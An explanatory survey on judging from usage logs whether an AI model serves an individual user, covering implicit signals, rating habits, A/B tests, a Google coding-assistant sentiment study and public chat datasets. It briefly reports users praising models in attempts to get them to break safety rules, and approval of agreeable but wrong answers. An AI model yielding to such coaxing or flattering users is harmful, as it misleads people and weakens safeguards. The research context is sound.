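# Judging from usage logs whether an AI model serves a particular user

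## What it means to judge a model's fit for one user from logs

Usage logs are an AI provider's records of how people use its assistant, including the messages they type, the answers they receive, the buttons they press, and when they leave and return. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use these records to compare language models, the programs that write the assistant's answers, and to decide which to offer. Most of these comparisons cover all users at once. The records are much less useful for judging whether a model serves one particular person.

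Take one user who brings an assistant an ordinary mixture of tasks: an email to redraft, a spreadsheet formula, a question about a rash. Two models are available, A and B. Which of them serves this person better? Per-user fit expresses the answer as a difference in expected benefit, where benefit means what the user gains by their own considered standards, including effects that show up only later. For a user u,

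fit of A over B for u = E[benefit to u with A − benefit to u with B]

where E stands for the average over the tasks that u tends to bring. A positive number means that A serves u better. A model can help u a great deal and still have a negative fit, if the other model would have helped more. The number also depends on the tasks, so a change of job can reverse its sign while both models stay as they were.

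Each conversation produces only one of the two benefits. If A answers the question about the rash, u acts on A's answer, and we never see what B would have written or what u would have done next. Putting the same question to B afterwards does not solve this, because by then u has learned from A's answer. Some websites come closer by showing two answers side by side and asking for a vote, but a vote records only which text the user preferred at the moment of reading. Any estimate of fit therefore has to compare some conversations with A to other conversations with B, and the comparison is fair only if the conversations are otherwise alike. They often are not when users choose their own model. For example, a programmer who saves one model for the hardest bugs will make it look worse. This is a case of confounding, which a later section addresses with a method from Stanford.

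The logs also don't show how much the user benefited, even from the model that did answer. An analyst has to use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for that benefit.

### The signals and their opposite readings

Some proxies are ratings, which users give by pressing a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. The rest are implicit signals, which are behaviour that the analyst treats as feedback though the user did not mean it that way. Each of the common implicit signals could result from either a good answer or a bad one.

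| Signal | If the answer served the user | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was correct and useful | The answer was agreeable and wrong |
| Regeneration (asking for a new answer to the same request) | The user liked the answer and wants more like it | The answer was useless |
| Rephrasing | The answer showed the user what to ask for next | The model misunderstood the request |
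| Editing | The draft was good enough to be worth polishing | The draft needed repair |
| Keeping | The text did its job | The user overlooked the fault |
| Abandonment | The user had what they came for | The user gave up |
| Return | Past help brings the user back | The problem is still there, or the employer pays for no other assistant |

Ratings are the most direct evidence of a user's opinion, but they are scarce. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant whose users had agreed to share their logs, and found 65 explicit dislikes (0.16%). The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which the paper treated as signs of dissatisfaction. Anyone who wants evidence about one user will have to rely mostly on indirect signals like these.

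A repeated request in a log may not mean that the user disliked the previous answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from user conversations, describes a user who asks for 20 themes for a children's summer camp, then for 20 more that should be creative, then for another 20. The paper classifies the last request as a "re-attempt without feedback", the same class it uses when a user repeats a request with only the word "Best" added. But the camp user may have liked the first 40 themes and wanted more to fill the summer.

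A rephrased request can also add a wish that the user had not mentioned. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and says only later that it should be vegan. They had a language model classify critical follow-ups from real conversations by whether the criticism would apply for every user who made the same request. The model judged that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. The researchers wanted to improve answers for everyone, so they set the rest aside. For judging per-user fit, the vegan remark is some of the best evidence in a log, because it shows something this user wants that others may not.

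Web search engineers met the same difficulty years earlier. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Struggling or Exploring?* that a long session with many queries can come from a searcher who is stuck or from one who is exploring on purpose. Hong and colleagues note that even a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may want to complain about it.

### Good abandonment

Researchers have studied the ambiguity of leaving more closely than the others. Search engines long treated a query as a failure if the user clicked on nothing. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) described "good abandonment", in which the user clicks on nothing because the results page has already met their need. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and close the page.

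To estimate how common this was, Li and colleagues drew 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's logs in the United States, China and Japan, each followed by no click or further search within 24 hours. They then judged by hand whether a results page could have answered each query. On phones the share was 54.8% in the United States, 49.8% in China and 32.3% in Japan; on PCs it was 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%. These are upper bounds, because the judgement assumed an ideal results page. When they looked at the pages Google actually returned, they thought the page had clearly or possibly answered 56% of the answerable PC queries and 70% of the mobile ones. They acknowledge that they were guessing at users' intentions throughout and could not tell from the logs whether anyone's need had been met.

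Better evidence comes from a later Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), in which trained judges reviewed video recordings of whole search sessions. By then, AI-written answers were increasingly appearing on the results page itself. The judges considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 6.5% of 5,009 queries with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresents difficult sessions, so these percentages do not apply to search traffic in general, but they do show that a click does not always mean success or an abandoned query failure.

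The team then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour alone. It combines signals because individual ones are misleading. A long stay on the results page counts towards success if the user scrolls little and does not reword the query, but counts much less if the user scans far down the page and tries again. On abandoned queries, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for the company's earlier rule. That is useful for comparing two versions of a search engine over a large number of sessions, but the model's prediction for a single abandoned query is wrong about a third of the time.

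Chat assistants are harder to judge from logs, because there is often no result to click and every conversation ends with the user leaving. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of how people interact with systems that write their answers, notes that users may leave as soon as they have what they want, without giving any positive feedback. The log can therefore show only one question and one reply, whether the answer was perfect or useless.

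### Three gaps between benefit and the record

Usage logs can lose information about how much a model benefits a user in three ways. The user's approval may not reflect the benefit, their behavior may not show their approval, and the provider may not record that behavior. It helps to distinguish these problems because fixing one does not fix the others.

Approval is the user's favourable reaction, shown by a rating, a comment or a return visit. It differs from benefit when users cannot yet tell how good an answer is, or like it for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. The user with the rash may be grateful tonight and find out next week that the advice was bad. In an experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*), people were less satisfied with the version of an assistant that kept best to correct answers under pressure than with three other versions. The emails they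 wrote with its help, however, showed no detectable difference in quality.

The feedback a user leaves in the logs depends on their rating habits as well as on whether they approve of the answers. Suppose that Ana and Ben use the same assistant and that it satisfies each of them 80% of the time. Ana never rates good answers and presses thumbs-down when one fails. Ben ignores failures and presses thumbs-up when an answer delights him. Thumbs-up therefore make up 0% of Ana's ratings and 100% of Ben's. An analyst who took these shares at face value would wrongly conclude that the assistant fails Ana completely and suits Ben perfectly. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones.

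The arithmetic is short. Let s be the probability that an answer satisfies the user, p the probability that the user rates a satisfying answer, and q the probability that the user rates a failure. If every rating is sincere,

share of thumbs-up = s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

Ana's p is zero, so her share is zero as long as she meets any failures. Ben's share is one as long as any answer delights him, because his q is zero. If a less extreme user with the same s of 0.8 rates one in ten satisfying answers and half of the failures, the share is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or about 44%. Nobody can calculate s from the share without knowing p and q.

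Counts of ratings per conversation are somewhat more informative than shares. If Ana moves to a model that satisfies her 90% of the time and still rates every failure, her thumbs-up share stays at 0%, but her thumbs-down fall from 20 to 10 per hundred conversations. This comparison works only if her rating habits stay the same. Counts are less useful for Ben, whose ratings would not change if a model turned all his failures into answers that were adequate but didn't delight him.

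Real users do behave somewhat like Ana and Ben. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, analysed about 30,000 conversations with a cooking and home-repair assistant on Amazon's Alexa. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, but only 16.7% of the conversations received one. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, which the researchers take to mean that people mostly rate after a strong experience, good or bad. When Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among the 78 who had given no feedback, the most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they did not know they could. The sample does not represent any wider population and is now old, but if a user does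 not know about the button, their logs will contain no thumbs-up or thumbs-down to interpret.

Reading the conversations is an unreliable way to recover the user's missing approval. The Alexa researchers had three annotators rate 100 conversations that users had also rated. The annotators agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users (0.24), and on average they scored more strictly than the users did. Hong and colleagues asked three customer-service professionals to guess whether a user had liked or disliked an answer, in balanced sets where random guessing would be right half the time. They were right in 66%, 68% and 74% of cases. Annotators who agree with each other may only share an outsider's view. The same doubt applies to Microsoft's video judges, who inferred success from what they saw on the screen and never asked the searchers.

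The last gap, between a signal and its record in the log, is mostly a matter of engineering. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), from Microsoft, explain that a web page typically logs a click by sending a small request to a server, and that the click can go unrecorded if the browser moves on before the request gets through. They describe a change that made clicks slightly slower, after which users appeared to click more because the tracking request had more time to arrive. AI assistants' logs have similar gaps. If a user retypes an answer into another program, a log of copy-button clicks won't show that they kept it. And according to Cooper and Zafiroglu, ChatGPT users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, so a thumbs-up for advice that later proved wrong stayed in the record.

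### A/B tests and the users an average hides

The standard way to compare two versions of an online product is the A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one version or the other and compares the averages of the two groups. In the form that Kohavi and colleagues describe, each user sees the same version at every visit. The provider computes each measure per user and then averages over the group.

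Random assignment is a strong remedy for confounding. When chance alone decides who gets which model, hard tasks and different rating habits are spread across the groups in roughly equal proportions, and the imbalance shrinks as the groups grow. Randomization does not help an evaluator choose what to count.

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, caused it to show very poor results to users in the test group. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. By the two goals that Bing's executives then cared about most, share of searches and revenue per search, the broken version looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked more on the advertisements, which were now more relevant by comparison. Over a longer period, those users would have gone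 to a competitor.

They learned to split the number of queries in a month into three quantities that multiply together: users, sessions per user and queries per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users. Queries per session should fall if people find things faster, but it can also fall because they gave up. Bing therefore chose sessions per user as a key measure, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. For a chat assistant, messages per conversation corresponds to queries per session and has the same defect.

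The choice of measure still changes verdicts. In a recent ranking experiment that Hwang and colleagues describe, clicks went up while predicted good abandonment went down; a team that watched only clicks would have recorded a clear gain. Across 12 experiments their measure of successful sessions agreed with sessions per user in seven, gave no clear result in four and pointed the opposite way in one. They add that agreement between the two does not prove that either captures satisfaction. (Favourable user tests also preceded OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew and which has a section of its own below.)

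Even if the measure recorded benefit perfectly, an A/B test would still give an average over users. If eight users out of ten gain 5 points from the new model and two lose 10, the average gain is 2 points and the provider releases the model. The average would be the same if all ten had gained 2 points, so it doesn't show that two users are much worse off.

If model A satisfies half of its group in a test and model B satisfies half of its own, the choice of model may make no difference to anyone, or A may satisfy exactly the people B fails, giving everyone a strong reason to prefer one of them. More data of the same kind will not distinguish these cases, because they produce identical results when each person is in only one group. Providers also break results down by language, device or type of task, which can show that some groups lose, but each group's result is still an average over its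 members. Comparing the models for one person requires within-user randomization, which switches that person between models at random. This requires many conversations, for sample-size reasons discussed with the Stanford method.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) examines how much individual users' rankings of models differ from the overall ranking, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The researchers ranked the models separately for each of 115 active users and correlated each personal ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.43 with Elo scores, a method from chess that adjusts the ratings after each vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method, which fits all of a user's votes at once. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail most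 individuals.

That may be true, but these numbers only weakly support it. A user needed only 25 votes to qualify, and the data covered 20 models, all from 2023 or earlier. At two models per vote, the least active users saw each model two or three times on average. A ranking based on so few votes would be noisy even for someone whose tastes matched everyone else's exactly. The two methods also gave widely different figures for the same votes, so it is hard to treat either figure as a measure of taste. The study does show that an overall ranking is not evidence about a particular user until someone checks it against that user's own experience.

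### Why tests without a user's history cannot replace logs

Given these difficulties, a provider might prefer to ignore the logs and compare both models on benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, but many people no longer use models in the way benchmarks test them. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to a model under controlled conditions, and the model answers each one with no memory of any previous exchange. In ordinary use, ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on them later, and Gemini can take the user's search history into account.

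In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured the difference this makes. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini, who pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers back. The researchers call this field evaluation. For the offline evaluation, they sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user attached. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or university subjects. Two came from MMLU, a test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts.

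On all nine recommendation prompts, answers from users' accounts varied more than offline answers. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla in 93% of offline answers and 35% of answers from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers from users' accounts also varied more on questions with one correct answer. On one MMLU question, they included all four choices, some of which never came up offline.

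The study has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues picked the four benchmark questions because the answers to them already varied, so the result is weak evidence about benchmark questions in general. Half of the people who began the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. Four of the 32 usable conversation links showed earlier messages in a chat that should have been new. The consumer apps may also add their own standing instructions, so part of the spread may have nothing to do with the user. The researchers did not ask participants whether the answer from their own account served them better than the offline one would have, so the variation could be useful tailoring or just random.

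Even with those reservations, the offline answers were a poor guide to what any given participant would see. The researchers also tried simulating users by giving the models either other people's past conversations or made-up personal profiles. The profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, more varied even than those for real users. On 514 MMLU questions, the same model's scores differed across ten simulated users by an amount comparable to the 3.7 percentage points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Invented histories can thus reproduce the amount of variation among users without reproducing any actual user. For the person with the email, the spreadsheet and the rash, fit depends on how each model behaves with that person's history attached, and a laboratory would need to ask for the logs to test that.

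## Google's coding assistant: how much nine weeks of logs say about one developer

Programmers often show their reaction to an AI assistant's answer in how they word their next request. One developer at Google followed a failed suggestion with "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tested whether a provider can use such wording as feedback. They used sentiment analysis, in which a program labels the emotional tone of a text. The tone is an implicit signal, which the analyst interprets as the developer's judgment of the previous answer.

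The researchers studied the tone of developers' messages because ratings were scarce. Cider Chat, the assistant built into a code editor that Google's engineers use, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people at work have little reason to press them. According to a theory from the 1990s, people apply social habits to computers without noticing, so the researchers expected developers to praise and scold the assistant even if they didn't rate it.

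The logs covered more than 10,000 users from 10 March to 11 May 2025. The study used a random sample of 372 users who had each made more than 10 requests, a cut-off based on median use. A sample of that size can estimate a percentage for all eligible users to within about 5 points, but it can't offer the same precision about any one of them.

The cut-off was meant to remove people who had typed a greeting to try out the tool. It would also remove anyone who asked a few real questions, got poor answers and stopped using the assistant. A cut-off near the median excludes about half of all users, possibly including those whom the assistant served worst.

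### How a prompt becomes a score

The scoring skips the first prompt of each conversation, since no answer comes before it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, gives each later prompt one of five labels, which the researchers converted to numbers: −1 for extremely negative, −0.5 for negative, 0 for neutral, 0.5 for positive and 1 for extremely positive. A conversation's score is the average over its scored prompts. If a developer complains once (−0.5) and then says thanks (0.5), the conversation scores 0, the same as one with no reaction at all.

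Developers often paste error messages into the chat, and the model tended to misclassify these as anger. For every prompt labelled negative, the researchers therefore used a second instruction to have a language model separate the developer's own words from the error text. The first model then scored only the developer's words. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020) noted that general-purpose sentiment tools tend to be unreliable on software engineers' writing because they were trained on texts such as film and product reviews.

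This kind of correction cannot help with the last answer in a conversation, because there is no later prompt to judge it by. There were about 6,300 such answers, one per conversation, and in each case it is uncertain why the user left. About 2,100 conversations had only one prompt, so they received no score.

### What one developer leaves behind

Dividing the totals by 372 gives the record of an average developer over the nine weeks.

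| | All 372 developers | Average per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | about 6,300 | 17 |
| Prompts | about 36,000 | 97 |
| Prompts scored for tone | about 29,900 | 80 |
| Labelled neutral | 75% of prompts | 73 |
| Labelled negative | 7% of prompts | 7 |
| Labelled positive | 1% of prompts | 1 |
| Thumbs ratings | about 200 (0.6%) | 0.5 |

Tone therefore gives about eight signals per developer on average, compared with half a signal from ratings. The ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so even if each conversation belonged to a different developer, about 250 of the 372 developers rated nothing in nine weeks. For most developers, tone is the only one of these two kinds of feedback available.

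The average of eight includes both heavy and light users. A developer who just passed the cut-off with 11 requests would leave about one signal. Strong reactions are even rarer, with roughly 70 extremely negative prompts and 11 extremely positive ones in the whole sample.

The eight signals are also unlikely to be eight separate pieces of evidence. A developer who spends an afternoon on one stubborn bug may complain four times in the same conversation, and those four complaints reflect one bad experience. (The paper also gives an average score per user of about 0.2 and takes it to mean that users lean negative. A positive number cannot mean that, and the proportions in the table imply an average slightly below zero, so the figure is best ignored.)

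### What labelling errors do to eight signals

To check the labels, two researchers judged each of 50 prompts per category in the context of the conversation. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic label matched their final judgement in 75% of cases (69% for positive prompts, 75% for neutral and 85% for negative).

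Agreement may be lower on ordinary traffic, because a sample drawn equally from each category contains many more emotional prompts than a random sample would. Annotators in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use reached a kappa of only 0.13 when judging the quality of interactions, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. In *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects*, Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked 81 students to label the tone of the same 30 statements in up to four survey rounds, and found that individual students agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels.

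Suppose each of a developer's eight signals has a 25% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, two will be wrong. The chance that all eight are right is 0.75⁸, or 10%, and the chance that three or more are wrong is 32%. The actual odds are slightly better because most signals are negative, and the model is most accurate on those. With seven negatives and one positive, the chance that all are right is 0.85⁷ × 0.69, or about 22%.

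Errors on this scale would seldom overturn a verdict of "mostly negative". But negative prompts outnumber positive ones by seven to one in the whole sample, so that verdict would fit nearly everyone and reveals little about this developer. Per-user fit requires a difference between two models, and the study had only one assistant. Imagine that a developer had used models A and B equally often and that the log held eight complaints. If the models were equally good and the complaints independent, a split of 6 to 2 or something more lopsided would still occur 29% of the time, and 7 to 1 or worse 7% of the time. Only a split of 8 to 0 would be hard to put down to luck, and at least one of those eight complaints would probably be a labelling error. (The section on Stanford's method takes up how many conversations a comparison needs.)

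The model's errors on the prompts it called neutral are a larger problem. The 75% figure for these prompts must mean that the human readers agreed with the model on three quarters of them. If it meant that the model had mislabelled a quarter of all truly neutral prompts, the model would have flagged at least a quarter of the follow-ups, but it flagged only about a tenth. In the remaining quarter, the readers saw satisfaction or dissatisfaction that the model had missed. At that rate, the model would have missed about 18 reactions among an average developer's 73 neutral prompts, more than twice the number it found. The readers checked only about 50 neutral prompts, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28.

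The ratings also suggest that tone misses a great deal. Of the roughly 200 answers that developers rated, only 32 were followed by a prompt labelled positive or negative. For the rest, the next prompt was neutral or there was no next prompt, even though the developer had cared enough to press a button. Where both signals existed, they tended to agree. The paper's chi-square of 7.98 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is decent evidence that tone and ratings are related. But there was only one answer with both signals for every 12 developers, so the comparison can't be used to check an individual.

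Developers probably express much of the dissatisfaction that their tone doesn't show by calmly correcting the assistant. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source developers who had agreed to share their sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. Users of one such agent, Claude Code, pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The tools and developers differ from those in Google's logs, but the gap between 46% and 7% is large enough to suggest that developers usually say what is wrong without sounding annoyed.

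### What a complaint mixes together

Nam and colleagues name personality and stress among the influences on tone. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary users with equal satisfaction and opposite rating habits, could also differ in how bluntly they write. Comparing a developer's prompts only with their own earlier ones removes the effect of stable temperament, but a deadline in the same fortnight as a new model could still change their tone.

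Hard tasks produce more complaints too. The developers who get the most from an assistant may be the ones who give it work it often fails at, and they will have more to object to than colleagues who ask only for routine code. An objection can also be part of work that goes well. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, used an AI classifier to find friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and to judge where it led. When users responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, the classifier judged the outcome productive in 81.5% of cases.

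Developers sometimes complain about an agent's work because their own request was incomplete. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected an agent or pushed back. In 27% the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the instructions. For example, an agent asked for pagination built a page that scrolls endlessly when the developer wanted numbered pages. A developer who usually writes short requests will complain more about any model than a colleague who spells everything out, so complaint counts are a poor way to compare the two developers. The same complaints could still be informative within one developer's record, because a model that correctly guesses that person's unstated wishes fits them better.

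Nam and colleagues acknowledge that users can also be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, gives the message "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong" as an example of frustration. The user is relying on a friend's mark, and the tone of the message doesn't show whether ChatGPT had made a mistake.

How readily people object also seems to depend on their skill with AI. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to grade users' skill and look for failures in about 21,000 public ChatGPT conversations. The least skilled users showed no sign of noticing 85.6% of failures, compared with 22.1% for the most skilled. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the grading counted critical engagement with answers as a sign of skill. Still, a log without complaints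 may come from someone the assistant serves well or from someone who doesn't notice its mistakes.

### Finding cases and measuring satisfaction

The researchers describe their method mainly as a filter for finding conversations worth reading, and "less as a comprehensive metric". The manual check supports using it as a filter. Readers would presumably confirm about 85% of the roughly 2,500 prompts labelled negative as real dissatisfaction, so a product team looking for complaints would waste little time. The researchers presented the work at a software engineering conference in April 2026, in a track for new ideas and emerging results, which suits such a limited claim.

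Another question in the paper is whether the filter yields a "more representative" set of cases than ratings do. The set is larger, but the results don't show that it is more representative. The filter selects failures that visibly annoy people, and these may be a small minority. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof estimated that overt signs such as complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures in older ChatGPT conversations. A team that read only the flagged cases could learn a lot about broken builds but very little about confident wrong answers that nobody questioned.

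Despite their caution elsewhere, Nam and colleagues propose using the score as a "proxy for ground-truth user satisfaction" to test other signals, such as conversation length. Conversations with negative scores averaged about 10 prompts, positive ones about 6 and neutral ones about 4. But a longer conversation contains more prompts that could be labelled negative. If every follow-up had the same 8% chance of a negative label, a two-prompt conversation would have an 8% chance of containing one, and a ten-prompt conversation would have a 53% chance. Negative conversations would therefore be longer on average even if length had nothing to do with frustration.

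The researchers averaged each developer's tone scores over four weeks and checked whether that person made at least one request in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which is statistically significant but low. Its square implies that tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Developers who did not return had more negative and more widely scattered scores. They may already have been using the assistant less, and having fewer conversations to average could explain some of the scatter. The researchers say that the correlation does not show cause and that they were not trying to build a model to predict who will leave. They suggest that average tone may still help a provider spot groups of users who are having a bad experience.

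A provider with many users can still make good use of a weak signal. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, which marks a prompt as negative if it contains any of a list of swear words and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, an outside developer who analysed the code, told Scientific American in *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that the purpose was to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Tangermann reported in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* that Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, confirmed that the company puts the count on a dashboard as one sign of whether people are having a good experience. Differences in temperament largely average out over many users if the mix of users and tasks stays much the same between releases.

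One developer produces little data to average, but that also makes the data quick to read. The Google researchers allowed themselves about three minutes to judge a prompt in context, so judging one person's seven negative prompts this way would take around 20 minutes. A reader could see which complaints concerned the same bug, which followed from a vague request and which pointed to a mistake the assistant keeps making for this person. The developer could do this better than anyone else, since they may remember whether the assistant's answers turned out to be right.

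## Public chat logs: what a user's next message reveals

Outsiders cannot read Google's logs, but two collections of about a million chatbot conversations each are public. Researchers have used them to study what users ask for in their next message and how annoyed they sound. An analyst can learn what was wrong with an answer from a reply such as "the meeting is on Tuesday".

### Who is in WildChat and LMSYS

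For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. About three quarters were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest with GPT-4. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so the researchers think most users had some connection with IT. Even so, 61.9% of the opening messages they sampled asked for help with writing and only 6.7% were about code. The models' answers are dated. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of WildChat's requests, failures were considerably less common.

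The other collection is *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations with 25 models that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered between April and August 2023 from the website that hosts Chatbot Arena. Almost half of the conversations are with one open model, Vicuna-13B. Zheng and colleagues describe most of the site's visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

Neither collection is well suited to measuring how well a model serves a particular user. LMSYS covers many models, but its published records contain no user identifier, so nobody can tell which conversations belong to the same person. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each internet address, which could link conversations, but its users chose between a GPT-3.5 page and a GPT-4 page. It also averages only about five conversations per address, and some users' addresses changed mid-conversation.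 *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed a later, larger release of WildChat, in which the average was 1.4, and advises caution about any result for individual users.

### How often follow-ups contain feedback

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted users' follow-up messages by hand. They counted only praise as positive feedback, and four kinds of message as negative: the user rephrases the request, says that something is wrong, says what is wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. Any other message, such as a new request, counted as no feedback.

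| User's message | LMSYS: messages with feedback | WildChat: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The feedback rates are much too high to apply to ordinary chats. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. The WildChat ones averaged about six user messages, while 59% of all WildChat conversations have only one, and people who keep writing often haven't yet got what they want. *WildReward* (2026), which used a language model to classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups, also found that only 1% were positive, the same share as among Google's developers. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated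 to the previous answer.

To study larger samples, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do the sorting. Human annotators agreed well on whether a message was praise, a complaint or neither (a kappa of 0.74), but the model matched the human label for only 55% of messages. It found 58% of the complaints, and only 30% of the messages it called complaints really were. (Those test results also imply that about three quarters of the messages contained no feedback, which doesn't fit the counts in the table, so the true frequency is uncertain.)

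### When the request was the problem

One of the researchers' examples of a rephrased request is "By house, I mean apartments, not condo". A model that had answered about houses would have done what the user literally asked. Many requests in WildChat leave the model to guess what the user wants, such as "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", which is not a question. As with the coding agents, a complaint may be partly due to the request.

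Liu and colleagues tested whether unclear requests lead to complaints by scoring requests from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including specificity. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31 and those that drew complaints averaged 0.23, with a similar gap in specificity. In WildChat, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.32, and specificity was 0.24 in both groups. So only the LMSYS data support the idea that unclear requests cause complaints, and many LMSYS visitors were testing models rather than trying to get something done. The WildChat result is only weak evidence against the idea, because a detector that mistakes so many ordinary messages for complaints would hide a real difference.

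Refusals explain little, since they made up less than 3% of answers in every group. The LMSYS requests that drew praise scored lowest of all, at 0.18. Many were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, in which the user used praise to encourage it.

An analyst can sometimes tell whether the model or the user caused a correction by checking the original request. If the user wrote "Tuesday" and the model scheduled Thursday, "I said Tuesday" counts against the model. If the request gave no day, the user is adding a detail they had left out. A rephrased request is harder to interpret because it often both changes the wording and adds detail.

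Complaint counts can make a model look worse than it is if the user sends it more vague requests. Suppose someone complains after 40% of their vague requests and 10% of their clear ones, whichever model answers. They use model A mainly on their phone, where 80% of their requests are vague, and model B at a desk, where 20% are. They will complain after 34% of their requests to A and 16% of their requests to B, although the two models serve them equally well.

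### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could be used to improve a model. From each collection, they took 20,000 conversations in which the detector had found a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini use the complaint to rewrite the disputed answer. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests from 20,000 random conversations. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to the 80 short two-part questions in the MTBench benchmark and to a sample of 500 longer questions from another benchmark, WildBench.

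| Model and source of conversations | MTBench: random → complaints | WildBench: random → complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 → 6.68 | 28.9 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 → 6.86 | 28.7 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 → 6.32 | 56.2 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MTBench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had before any training. The researchers suggest this is because WildBench requests are more than five times as long and spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

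Another possible explanation is the detector's errors. If most of the supposed complaints were ordinary follow-ups, GPT-4o-mini was often adjusting good answers to fit messages that weren't about them.

### Repairing answers with known errors

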